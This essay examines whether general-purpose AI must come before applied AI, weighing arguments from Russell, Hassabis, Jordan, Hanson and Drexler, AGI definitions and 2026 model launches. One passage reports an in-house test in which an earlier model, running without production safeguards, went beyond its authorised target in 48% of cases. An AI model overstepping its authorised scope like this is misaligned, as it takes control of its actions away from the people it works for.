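# Whether general AI must be solved before AI is applied to other problems

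## The question and the terms it depends on

A laboratory that wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) to cure a disease has two broad options. It can build a system for that disease by gathering data on patients and proteins, training a program to predict which molecules might help, and testing those molecules in the lab. Or it can put its money and staff into the much larger effort to build general-purpose AI, roughly a machine that can learn any work people do, and then apply it to the disease. Few laboratories can afford both. The same choice arises for poverty, crop yields and unproved theorems, and AI researchers disagree about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards, a plan Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* quotes him describing. Others would work on each problem directly.

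### Four claims that people run together

"General AI first" can mean at least four things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

The strict ordering claim is that AI cannot solve other problems until somebody has solved general-purpose AI. It is the boldest of the four and the easiest to refute, since one counterexample would be enough. That counterexample would be a problem that people cared about before anyone applied AI to it, and that they solved with AI before general-purpose AI existed. Most of the argument is then about what counts as the problem. A program that predicts how a drug binds to a protein has solved something, but the patients are still ill, and a defender of strict ordering can always reply that the illness was the problem. The claim is only worth testing if its defenders name the problem in advance.

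The weaker speed claim is that building general-purpose AI first is the fastest route to the cure, though other routes exist. Testing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different approach, so the evidence will always be somewhat indirect. It would count against the claim if specialised projects kept delivering cures while general-purpose AI stayed years away, or if general-purpose AI arrived and cures came hardly any faster because clinical trials and manufacturing were the slow part. One quick success with a specialised system refutes strict ordering but is only slight evidence against the speed claim. A laboratory that cures one disease in five years still has thousands left, and a general system might cure many of them at once.

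The payoff claim is that general-purpose AI would bring far more benefit than a collection of specialised systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes it in nearly those words in *If We Succeed* (2022), and adds that this prospect drives massive investment in the field. The claim would be doubtful if AI systems grew more general year after year but gave their users little that cheaper specialised tools did not already provide. Even if the claim is true, it does not settle what the laboratory should do this year, because the larger benefit may also take longer to reach.

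The spillover claim is that work on particular applications produces methods that advance general-purpose AI. Russell thinks it reasonable to expect fundamental advances to continue as people find new applications that existing techniques cannot handle. On this account, somebody invents a method for one such application, and it turns out to work elsewhere. Evidence against the claim would be a historical record in which nobody reused anything from specialised projects and the general advances came from people who had aimed at generality from the start. The spillover claim is hard to reconcile with strict ordering, since it treats applications as part of how general-purpose AI gets developed. It is compatible with the payoff claim, and Russell holds both.

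### General-purpose AI, specialised systems and general models

Russell defines general-purpose AI as systems "capable of quickly learning to perform at a high level in any task environment" that people, alone or in groups, can handle well. A task environment is the setting in which a system acts and the standard for success in that setting, such as a chessboard and checkmate, or a hospital ward and the recovery of its patients. Because the definition includes work that takes a company rather than a single scientist, such as bringing a drug to market, a machine that met it could learn to do what a whole drug company does.

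In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?*, Russell defined such a system slightly differently, as one that could already do, or very quickly learn to do, any intellectual task that people do, at least as well as they can. This definition seems to leave out manual skills, which the written one includes. He also said that "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are other names for the same goal, and that he chose "general purpose" partly because it sounded less threatening than "superintelligent".

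A specialised system is designed and trained for a single problem or a narrow class of problems. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Software that checks chip designs for errors before production is another. A specialised system can also be built with general tools. Russell's essay gives the example of the new monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which began as a few minutes' work in a probabilistic programming language. In such a language, the programmer describes how uncertain events give rise to data, and ready-made algorithms do the inference.

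A general model is a single model that developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. Large language models are the main kind. OpenAI released one, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) lists tasks that OpenAI says the model can do or help with, including a legal contract, a 3D game, a circuit-board layout, a draft tax return and an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. Russell's definition of general-purpose AI requires quick learning in *any* task environment. Doing many tasks well does not by itself meet that definition, since the model's training may simply have covered those tasks.

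A single score also cannot show how close a model is to general AI. Russell points out that a search engine has an excellent memory but no ability to plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. He concludes that a one-dimensional scale of intelligence does not apply to machines. He would expect machines on the way to general AI to be very good at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. His examples are old-fashioned programs, so how far his point applies to general models has to be measured.

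### How developers train and test general models

Several machine-learning terms recur in the debate. In pretraining, developers train a large neural network on an enormous body of text or other data, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next, usually the next word. In fine-tuning, they train that network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a particular job or manner of answering. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score, and changes so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Its first successes were in games such as backgammon and Go, and OpenAI credits Astra partly to advances in it, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

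Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, as when practice at writing code makes a model better at logic puzzles. If transfer is strong, work on generality also helps with the disease, even when nobody is working on the disease directly. If it is weak, a general model is closer to a bundle of skills that each have to be trained separately, and the laboratory may as well train only the one it needs.

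Fine-tuning also blurs the laboratory's choice. The laboratory can fine-tune another organisation's pretrained general model on its own disease data, and much of the resulting system's ability then comes from that organisation's work on generality. So the success of a specialised system is not always evidence for ignoring general AI.

### What "fully solved" could mean

The claim that general AI must be fully solved before AI can be applied to other problems depends on what "solved" means, and the field has not agreed on a definition. Days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times). *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists four incompatible definitions. OpenAI's is based on economic value, the researcher François Chollet's on efficiency of learning, Google DeepMind's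 on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how far AI speeds up research. The most important distinction for the order of work is between human level at every task, fast learning of any new task, and reliable use without supervision.

If "solved" means human level at every task, strict ordering fails almost by definition. Hassabis's definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, comes close to this. Unless machines gain every ability at the same time, they will master some tasks before others, and there is no obvious reason why the tasks that a cure requires should come last. The speed claim also looks weak, because the laboratory would be waiting for skills that have no bearing on its disease, such as comedy or diplomacy.

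The answer changes if general AI is defined by fast learning. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Russell's definition is similar because it includes "quickly learning". Such a machine might know nothing about the disease when it is finished, but it would become good at the subject from little experience. Under this definition, strict ordering becomes an empirical claim. It could hold where data are so scarce that only a fast learner would make progress, as with a disease that has a few dozen known patients. It fails wherever a laboratory can make up for slow learning with more data or with engineering by hand.

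OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits that definition into breadth and autonomy, and reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer but 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Reliability is separate from both. 虎嗅网 reports that when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the length of task that a leading model can finish on its own drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes. These figures are secondhand, but even if the exact values are off, a model that can do a day's work half the time is far from one that a laboratory can leave alone for a day.

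Reliability also includes judging what the user wants, and reports conflict on how well models do this. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells users they can delegate with greater confidence. It cites an in-house test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while an earlier model running without production safeguards did so in 48% of cases. Nearly three months later, the AI commentator thezvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user had asked for. One reviewer's impression is weak evidence, though he says most feedback on the model was negative.

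If "solved" means reliable without supervision, the laboratory has little reason to wait for general AI to be solved. Its chemists test every suggestion anyway, and a model that is right one time in five may be well worth using where tests are cheap. If such a supervised general model produced a cure, that would refute strict ordering, but it would also support people who had bet on generality. A verdict on one of the four claims therefore does not settle the others.

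### An old aim, and who now claims to have reached it

Generality was an aim of AI research from the start. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. Simon and Newell thought that programs which search by rules of thumb, as people do, would be able to solve ill-structured problems too. They predicted, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), that within "a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would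 be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

They put no date on that. They did give ten years for four narrower predictions: a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. Judging by Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and Deep Blue, the machine that fulfilled it, was a specialised system with none of the range that Simon and Newell had foreseen. This is some evidence that a particular problem can be solved before general AI is, though chess is very different from a problem such as disease.

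The two men kept to the larger aim, and by the end of 1958 had written a *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. Over the following decades, the label "artificial intelligence" came to cover chess programs and spam filters. In 2001, according to 虎嗅网, researchers who needed a title for a book about the original ambition adopted the phrase "artificial general intelligence", suggested by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They learned some years later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997.

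People disagree about whether anyone has built AGI yet. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, Fried reported. When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, the researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no definition or evidence. ARC Prize tested Astra and is "not claiming that it is AGI". It has not treated high scores on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as proof of AGI, although its *Results* table shows that models from three developers had passed 97% by November 2026. In October, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years off, according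 to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had earlier named continual learning, memory and consistency among the missing pieces. On 1 December, Altman promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, but Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* does not report him claiming that AGI had arrived.

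## The case for building general AI first

Stuart Russell has argued at length for the value of general-purpose AI, but never as a rule about what to build first. He made the case in pieces, in his 2022 essay, in a book and in several interviews. Put together, the pieces run roughly like this:

1. Most problems that people care about call for several abilities at once, such as seeing, planning, reasoning and understanding language.
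2. A system that engineers patch case by case keeps meeting cases that nobody foresaw.
3. A general-purpose system would have all human knowledge and skills, so nobody would need to assemble a new team of specialists for each project.
4. General-purpose AI would therefore bring far more benefit than a collection of specialised systems.

The four steps in this list don't address order, so a conclusion about what to build first needs a further premise, for example that specialised systems would take longer to bring the same benefits or could never bring them. The steps are still worth testing one at a time, because any argument for building general AI first would need similar ones.

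### Problems that need several abilities at once

Russell's main example is building a factory. In Ford's 2018 interview *Stuart J. Russell*, he imagined training a deep-learning system, a neural network with many layers, on billions of records of how people had built factories. He called this a pipe dream. No such records exist, and even if they did, he thought building factories that way would make no sense, because the builder has to draw up plans, reason about physical obstructions and understand the structure of the buildings.

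Russell made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) about running a government and teaching molecular biology. In both jobs, much of the situation is hidden (a student's mind, the state of a whole country), most of the rules are unknown, and results take a long time to appear. Researchers had tools for each of these difficulties separately but no general method for handling them all together. The systems they built for such tasks needed a great deal of problem-specific engineering and were often very brittle.

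This seems right about factories but weaker as a claim about problems in general, and Russell gives exceptions. He told Ford that deep learning should be good at predicting how well particular drugs will work, and that it may do very well with genomic data. He did not expect it to diagnose patients as a doctor does, which he compared to finding the fault in a car without knowing how cars work. One disease can therefore involve tasks of both kinds. But a problem that needs many abilities does not require one machine that has them all, since a laboratory can give the predictions to a specialised system and leave the diagnosis and planning to its staff.

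The case for a single machine is stronger when the hard part is combining knowledge from different specialties. Russell gives climate science as an example in McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*. There are specialists in the atmosphere, the oceans, clouds, migration and peat bogs, but he doubts that anyone has the whole picture in mind, as an AI system could. However, he offers no evidence that the lack of an overview is what holds the field back.

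One part of the factory argument now looks weak. Russell saw no possibility that purely deep-learning systems could orchestrate activities as long and complex as building a factory. The general models of 2026 are based on deep learning, and GPT-6 Astra can already automate some multi-step workflows, though these are far simpler than building a factory. This progress counts more against his view of deep learning than against his premise, since a general model may manage such work precisely because it combines several abilities.

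### The girl on the roundabout

Russell's evidence that patching fails comes from the early versions of Google's self-driving car. As he described them to Ford, the vision software was fairly good at detecting vehicles, lane markers, obstacles and pedestrians. It passed this information to a controller, which used logical rules to determine the car's actions. The engineers had to add new rules every day. For example, the car might come to a roundabout where a girl was riding her bicycle the wrong way, and there would be no rule for that. Russell thought this design would probably never work, because there are always more rules to write and a single missing one can kill somebody.

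Russell's remedy was lookahead. A chess program uses the rules of the game to work out where the possible moves would lead, then picks the one with the best result, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each position. He wanted a car with no ready-made policy for a situation to compare the outcomes of its possible actions in the same way, taking into account what other road users might do. Such a car could cope with the girl even though nobody had anticipated her.

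But a car that looks ahead is still a specialised system, so the story is good evidence against writing a rule for every case but hardly any for waiting until general-purpose AI exists. Russell's later remarks fit this reading. He noted in *Human Compatible* that by 2019 the best test vehicles had driven millions of miles on public roads without serious incident. In his essay, he called the project of Waymo, Google's self-driving subsidiary, industry-leading, and said it uses deep learning to handle raw sensor data and builds the rest of the system from separate parts with well-defined meanings.

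The history of self-driving cars also suggests that reliability was a larger obstacle than breadth. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns demonstrated a van that could keep its lane, change lanes and overtake on a German autobahn. Russell told Ford that a demonstration only has to work briefly, whereas a safe vehicle has to run for decades without a significant failure. A general-purpose system would have to meet the same standard. Its wider knowledge would help if most failures came from ignorance of the world, as when a car follows old lane markers into a wall because it does not recognize that roadworks have shifted the lane. Russell does not estimate how many failures are of this kind.

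### One system in place of many teams

Building a bridge or a factory takes specialists from many disciplines, organised in layers of contractors and subcontractors. In the essay, Russell argues that general-purpose AI would make these "armies of specialists" unnecessary because every copy could draw on everything humanity knows. The copies would differ only in their bodies: legged robots for construction or surgery, wheeled ones for haulage, and quadcopters for inspection. In principle, anyone could call on an organisation of software and robots to design a bridge, improve crop yields or cook dinner for a hundred guests.

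This rests on an argument about costs. Specialised systems have to be paid for again with each new problem, while a general system costs a very large sum to build but little to reuse. The general system is cheaper overall if there are enough problems and reuse really is cheap. The argument is a serious one when there are thousands of diseases, and it is the main support for step 4.

Russell used travel to illustrate cheap reuse to the McKinsey Global Institute. Two hundred years ago, by his rough estimate, going to Australia was a five- or ten-year project that cost billions in modern terms and carried an 80% chance of death. Now he can tap his phone and arrive the next day. He expects human-level AI to turn construction, education and scientific research into similar services. But travel became cheap without general AI, through the combined work of shipbuilders, aircraft engineers, airlines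 and booking-software developers. This is the kind of piecemeal progress that general AI is supposed to beat. Russell could reply that it took two centuries for travel alone, and that a general technology would do the same for everything at once. The example shows the value of a cheap service, but not whether building general AI first is the fastest way to get one.

A store of human knowledge would also not solve every problem. People already know how to build bridges and make dinner, but if nobody understands a disease, existing knowledge will not contain the cure, and somebody still has to run experiments and wait for patients to respond. Moreover, step 3 describes a mature system. Russell told Ford that an early AGI would not be able to learn everything about how the world works by itself, and that people would still have to provide much of its knowledge. Those people would presumably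 include specialists, so AGI would not reduce the need for teams of specialists until some time after it was built.

### What a tenfold larger economy would be worth

Russell estimates the economic value of using general AI to give everyone on Earth, sustainably, a living standard that a developed country would consider respectable. He leaves aside more ambitious goals such as endless life and faster-than-light travel. He takes a respectable standard to be the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Reaching it would raise annual world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, a gain of $674 trillion a year.

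He then works out the net present value of that gain, meaning the lump sum today that would be worth as much as the whole stream of future income. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, and Russell discounts the future at 5% a year. For a constant stream that never ends, the present value is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate:

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

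This assumes that the whole gain arrives immediately. If the technology is introduced gradually, Russell's estimate is $9.4 quadrillion over ten years or $6.8 quadrillion over twenty. He does not state what path he assumed, so the lower three rows below give simple paths for comparison, using his yearly gain and discount rate with continuous discounting.

| How the gain arrives (values in $ quadrillion) | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
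|---|---|---|
| Russell's figures | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| World GDP grows by the same percentage each year | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| World GDP rises by the same amount each year | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Nothing changes until the last day, then everything does | 8.2 | 5.0 |

His figures are close to those for steady percentage growth, so he probably had something like that in mind. The economy would have to grow about 26% a year for one decade or 12% a year for two. That is much faster than the last tenfold rise in world GDP per person, which by his account took from 1820 to 2010, or about 1.2% a year. The bottom row also gives the value today of a general-purpose AI that arrives complete in ten or twenty years and transforms the economy at once.

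The estimate rests on several other assumptions. The least troubling is that the world economy would stay at $76 trillion forever without general-purpose AI. If it grew at 3% a year until it reached $750 trillion on its own, having general-purpose AI immediately would still be worth about $11.7 quadrillion. The discount rate matters more, since 3% would give $22.5 quadrillion and 7% would give $9.6 quadrillion. Russell also counts only income, without subtracting the costs of developing the technology, building the robots or powering them.

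He acknowledges other obstacles after the calculation but does not put figures on them. Companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology, and economic incentives may slow its spread. Land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive.

The main weakness of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion figure as an argument for building general AI first is that it compares a rich world with today's world. Step 4 depends on the difference between a world with general-purpose AI and one with many good specialised systems, and Russell never estimates what the specialised systems would bring. If they could deliver half of the increase just as soon, generality would be worth half as much. The figure also includes no new cures, because Russell bases it on using existing technology more effectively and at greater scale. Someone trying to cure a disease would have to value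 a cure separately.

The payoff claim could still be true. Even a hundredth of Russell's total would be $135 trillion, well over the $76 trillion he gives for annual world output. Russell uses the estimate largely to explain the heavy investment in the field, and it does explain it. He then argues that, with incentives this large, researchers must work out how to keep control of such machines.

### What Russell does not claim

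Nothing in the essay, these interviews or the discussion of specialised AI in *Human Compatible* supports the claim that general AI must be solved before AI is applied to other problems, and several of Russell's remarks contradict it. When James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, asked whether AI could help people make new kinds of discovery, Russell said it already did. He cited computational chemistry, where researchers use AI to search for molecules and materials with a given property. He also said that even fairly simple AI tutors had proved very effective, and that they now had to reach the people who needed them.

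His harshest remark about specialised systems, in the NZ Herald, is that such "tool AI" "couldn't plan its way out of a paper bag". The system in question could only check documents for lawyers, but it did that job. It found 94% of the offending passages in 26 seconds, while the lawyers found 85% and took 92 minutes on average.

Russell even doubts that narrow AI is a separate thing. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, he says "there isn't a whole lot of evidence that narrow AI actually exists," because people who build a system for one application tend to develop technology with many others. His example is a project to read handwritten digits on cheques, which led to a widely used kind of neural network. He also rejects the claim that most AI researchers have lost sight of the long-term goal. He had been less sure two years earlier, when he told Ford that researchers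 had often neglected the "general-purpose" part of the goal in favour of easier subtasks.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that research on tool AI can and often does bring general-purpose AI closer, particularly when researchers with "good taste" attack problems that current general methods cannot handle. By good taste he means giving the machine a way to find the solution for itself, instead of writing down what a clever person would do in each situation. He says DeepMind's AlphaGo team beat the world's best Go players "without really working on Go". The team improved two fairly general techniques, lookahead search and reinforcement learning, and a later version of the program, AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi within a day. The rule-writers at Google were also working on a specialised system, but they lacked good taste in this sense. Russell is therefore distinguishing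 between methods, and a laboratory working on a single disease can use either kind.

He also uses AlphaZero to describe what remains to be done. It works only for two-player games in which both sides can see the whole board, chance plays no part and the rules are known in advance. It could not play poker or drive a car, because both require estimating things it cannot see. It looks perhaps 20 or 30 steps ahead, and Russell told Ford that for a robot, the same number of muscle-like commands would cover only a few milliseconds. If researchers gradually removed these limits, they would have a system that could learn to operate in almost any circumstances. Somebody could ask it to design a high-speed boat or find out what was wrong with a dog.

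On this account, each limit researchers remove opens up more problems that people can start on straight away. Russell expects no "single finishing line". He thinks different classes of problem will be solved one after another, and that superhuman tools for military or corporate strategy may come before machines that can understand complex text. If so, a policy of finishing general AI first would be hard to carry out, because there would be no clear moment to turn to applications.

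Russell also offers little support for the claim that general AI is the quickest route to solving other problems. That claim requires some idea of when general AI will arrive, and Russell declined to give Ford a numerical forecast. He thought the missing breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines, so no trend could predict them. He likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The story is a good warning against saying that a breakthrough will never happen, but it gives a laboratory no reason to expect its own breakthrough soon.

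### Hassabis's two steps

Demis Hassabis comes much closer to saying that general AI should come first. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he recalled that DeepMind's business plan, which he pitched to venture capitalists in 2010, was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By solving intelligence he meant building AGI, and by everything else he meant mainly science and medicine. He thought there were too many big questions for one person to tackle in a lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help experts in every field work faster. This is a version of the speed claim, and like Russell's argument, it depends on the idea that a general system can be reused with little extra effort.

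Sixteen years later, Hassabis says the broad arcs of the plan have gone "unbelievably well", and that the company may return to the plan's exact words as its mission statement. He still runs the company, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. In the same conversation, he said there were too few clear benefits to show the public, and that the industry should actually cure cancer instead of talking about it hypothetically.

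DeepMind applied AI to other problems without first building general AI. It began with Atari games, and for months its system could not win a single point at Pong, the simplest of them. The company then moved on to Go. Hassabis regarded games as a proving ground, and says the important question about Go was whether the approach would carry over to other fields. As soon as the team came home from AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul, it began work on AlphaFold, a specialised system for predicting protein structures. AGI did not exist then, and in Hassabis's view it still does not.

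This history is hard to reconcile with strict ordering. It fits the speed claim better, since DeepMind may have had suitable methods available only because it had been aiming at generality. But one company's record is not enough to establish whether a laboratory that worked only on proteins would have achieved the same result later, sooner or not at all.

Hassabis also has a test for which problems need not wait for general AI. In a conversation with Manyika, by then a Google executive, he says that a problem suits present-day AI if it meets three conditions (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). It should involve searching an enormous space of possible answers. There should be enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. And there should be a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free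 energy of a molecule. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, so a program cannot try them all, but it can learn which few are plausible and search among those. Hassabis says that many problems fit this description. He looks among them for what he calls root nodes, problems whose solution opens up whole branches of further research, and he mentions fusion energy, weather and the design of materials.

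The general-first view is more persuasive for problems that fail this test. Hassabis says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that current systems cannot do it. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says current systems clearly could not. If a field is stuck because nobody has had the right idea, a faster search for answers to the old question may not help, but a machine that can come up with new ideas might. Still, Hassabis expects that for the next decade or so human experts will supply the hypotheses and AI will make those experts far more productive, so even these problems may not have to wait for AGI.

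At Stanford he described the order he would have preferred. Researchers would have built AGI slowly, in an institution like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, and it might have arrived ten years later. Meanwhile, they would have used parts of the work to build specialised systems against disease, so that society "wouldn't need to wait" for the benefits. In his account, chatbots overturned that plan. Transformers, the neural networks behind them, learned language from internet text far better than he had expected. That made general models a commercial product and started what he thinks may be the most ferocious competition the technology industry has ever seen.

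## The case for other orders

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, thinks the plan Hassabis pitched to investors had the order backwards. He told the psychologist Stephen José Hanson that the idea of solving intelligence first and letting it solve other problems was "just so wrong on so many levels" (AIhub, *What is AI? Stephen Hanson in conversation with Michael Jordan*, 2021). If chemical engineers had thought that way, he said, they would have waited for somebody to solve intelligence and then let it build the chemical factories.

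### Jordan and the artificial chemist

Jordan made the argument at length in an essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, posted in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019. He calls the attempt to build a machine with human abilities "human-imitative AI" and contrasts it with two other aims. Intelligence augmentation extends what people can do, as a search engine extends their memory. Intelligent infrastructure is the web of data, computation and physical equipment behind services such as transport, medicine and finance. He argues that success at imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving problems of augmentation and infrastructure.

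Jordan uses cars to explain why it is not sufficient. Even a perfect imitation of a human driver would still be one driver among many, and roads work badly partly because drivers act separately. He expects a good automated transport system to look more like air traffic control. He told Hanson that if each plane decided for itself what to do, the result would probably be chaos. His reason is economic. When two people want the same stretch of road, how much each of them needs it depends on the circumstances, so somebody has to design prices or rules for sharing it, and a better artificial driver would not provide them. In slides for a lecture, Jordan (2023) called autonomy a secondary goal at best.

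A defender of general AI can answer that Russell's definition covers whatever people can do in groups, and groups of people designed air traffic control. A machine that met the definition could presumably also design a road-pricing scheme. Jordan's example is therefore a stronger objection to copying one person's intelligence than to building general-purpose AI. Jordan could still reply that the machine would have to find out what millions of travellers want, which takes the kind of infrastructure he has in mind.

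To show that imitation is not necessary, Jordan uses the essay to compare AI with chemical engineering. People who wanted chemical factories obviously should not have started by creating an artificial chemist to figure out how to build them. He also told Hanson that the science was not all worked out when people began building factories, and that they learned by trying things, some of which failed.

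This is a good argument against strict ordering, but the answer is obvious only because nobody at the time could have built an artificial chemist. Waiting for one would have taken more than a century. General models are now on sale, so a chemical company in 2026 can ask one about reactor design right away and loses nothing by doing so before it builds the plant. It would have to wait only for a machine that could take over the whole job.

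The analogy also doesn't test the claim about speed. The chemical industry already had general intelligence, in the form of human chemists. Its history shows that human intelligence was enough to build factories over several decades, but not how much faster the work would have gone with a million artificial chemists as well.

Hanson replied to the essay with *AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing*. In the conversation, his evidence was mostly that the technology worked. At a conference in about 2017, he had asked Google researchers how their translation program dealt with syntax. They told him they did not know much about that and were not really working with a linguist, yet the program translated extremely well. Hanson found their ignorance frightening. But when Jordan predicted that such work would not be very successful in the real world, Hanson correctly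 answered that people were already using it successfully.

He also thinks neural networks develop abilities that nobody could predict from their statistics. His example is a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. As Hanson tells it, Tesauro at first trained the program by playing against it himself, so Hanson asked what would happen when it met a better player. Tesauro then had two networks play each other for about a month, and the program began to beat him, though he didn't know how. An engineer who works backwards from a known need might never have tried this.

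Jordan mainly disputed whether these successes counted as AI. He praised DeepMind's work on protein folding as a lasting contribution to knowledge but denied that it was AI, calling it optimisation and biological knowledge brought together by good engineering. He called winning games a parlour trick with beautiful mathematics underneath, and objected to the step from there to discovering the secret of intelligence and curing cancer. His reply is partly about words, because if every useful result counts as engineering, no result could ever be evidence for AI. Hanson did not defend waiting for general AI, and he doubted that a network with 70 trillion adjustable numbers would suddenly become intelligent.

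Jordan and Hanson's disagreement about the origin of backpropagation bears on the spillover claim. Backpropagation is the method for working out how much each number inside a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Jordan said that the psychologist David Rumelhart had reinvented equations that control engineers, who had no interest in the brain, had worked out in the 1960s. Hanson replied that Rumelhart came from a totally different direction and wanted to know how a parallel system could turn inputs into outputs. These accounts can both be true. Practical work produced the mathematics, but on Jordan's account it did not spill over, since someone studying the mind had to rediscover it.

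The arrival of general models has not changed Jordan's mind. In Thriving on Overload (2025), a podcast, he still objected to the idea of AI beating human intelligence, because people do not really understand human intelligence. That autumn, he lectured on his paper *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*. In its introduction, quoted by fxdiebold (2025) in *The Stat / Econ / Computer Science Interface*, he writes that public discussion of AI often seems "untethered to reality". Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, thought his account of the field's history left out two important parts, but she agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline whose systems work as claimed.

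### Drexler's services

Jordan wants engineers to build large systems around human needs, and he cares little whether anyone calls them intelligent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that such systems could add up to general intelligence. He calls this idea comprehensive AI services.

A service performs a task, such as translating a text. Developing a service also consists of tasks. People choose what the service should do, design it, train it, test it, put it into use, collect feedback and upgrade it. Once AI systems do most of this work, developing new services is itself one of the available services.

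Suppose a laboratory wants to predict which molecules will damage the liver, and no existing service can. It describes the task, and one AI system finds suitable data, another designs and trains a model, and a third tests the model on molecules it has not seen. The laboratory's staff check that the model does what they asked for, and from then on AI can predict liver damage. None of these systems has to understand medicine as a whole or have plans of its own. Together they can still acquire one ability after another, and Drexler equates general intelligence with this capacity.

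The scheme depends on separating learning from competence. In software, one system can do the training and another can do the work. People tend to think of the two together because a surgeon, for example, both learns an operation and performs it. Drexler expects progress to accelerate because AI research also consists of tasks, and services that automate those tasks would help build better services. He considers this the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. General agents, single systems that pursue goals across many fields, would be one product among others. He thinks the world would probably already have superintelligent services by the time anyone built a very powerful general agent.

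Drexler clearly rejects strict ordering, but his scheme still implies an order, which puts him closer to Hassabis than to Jordan on this point. The service that develops other services is extremely general, and anyone facing thousands of diseases would want it before starting on most of them. A supporter of the speed claim could accept nearly everything Drexler says and still conclude that researchers should automate AI development first.

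The obvious objection is that a single integrated agent may be cheaper, because, as in Russell's argument, the cost of building it is spread over many tasks. To take invented figures, suppose a specialised service costs $11 million, while a general model costs $1 billion to build and another $1 million to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, in millions of dollars, the costs are equal when

1,000 + *n* = 11*n*, so *n* = 100.

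With more than a hundred tasks, the general model is cheaper. Separate services also have to pass work to one another. If a job passes through ten services that each succeed 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. An agent that follows the whole job might detect that the seventh step is inconsistent with the second. It may also need less human supervision, which gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to prefer it.

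Drexler answers the arithmetic by arguing that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do a narrow job, as when a translation program uses knowledge of politics to choose the right word. Developers can also pool experience from many systems and spread the cost of learning. The same billion-dollar model could then support a hundred services, each with a limited task, and the arithmetic would give the same result. The arithmetic therefore supports general models but has little bearing on the choice between services and a general agent.

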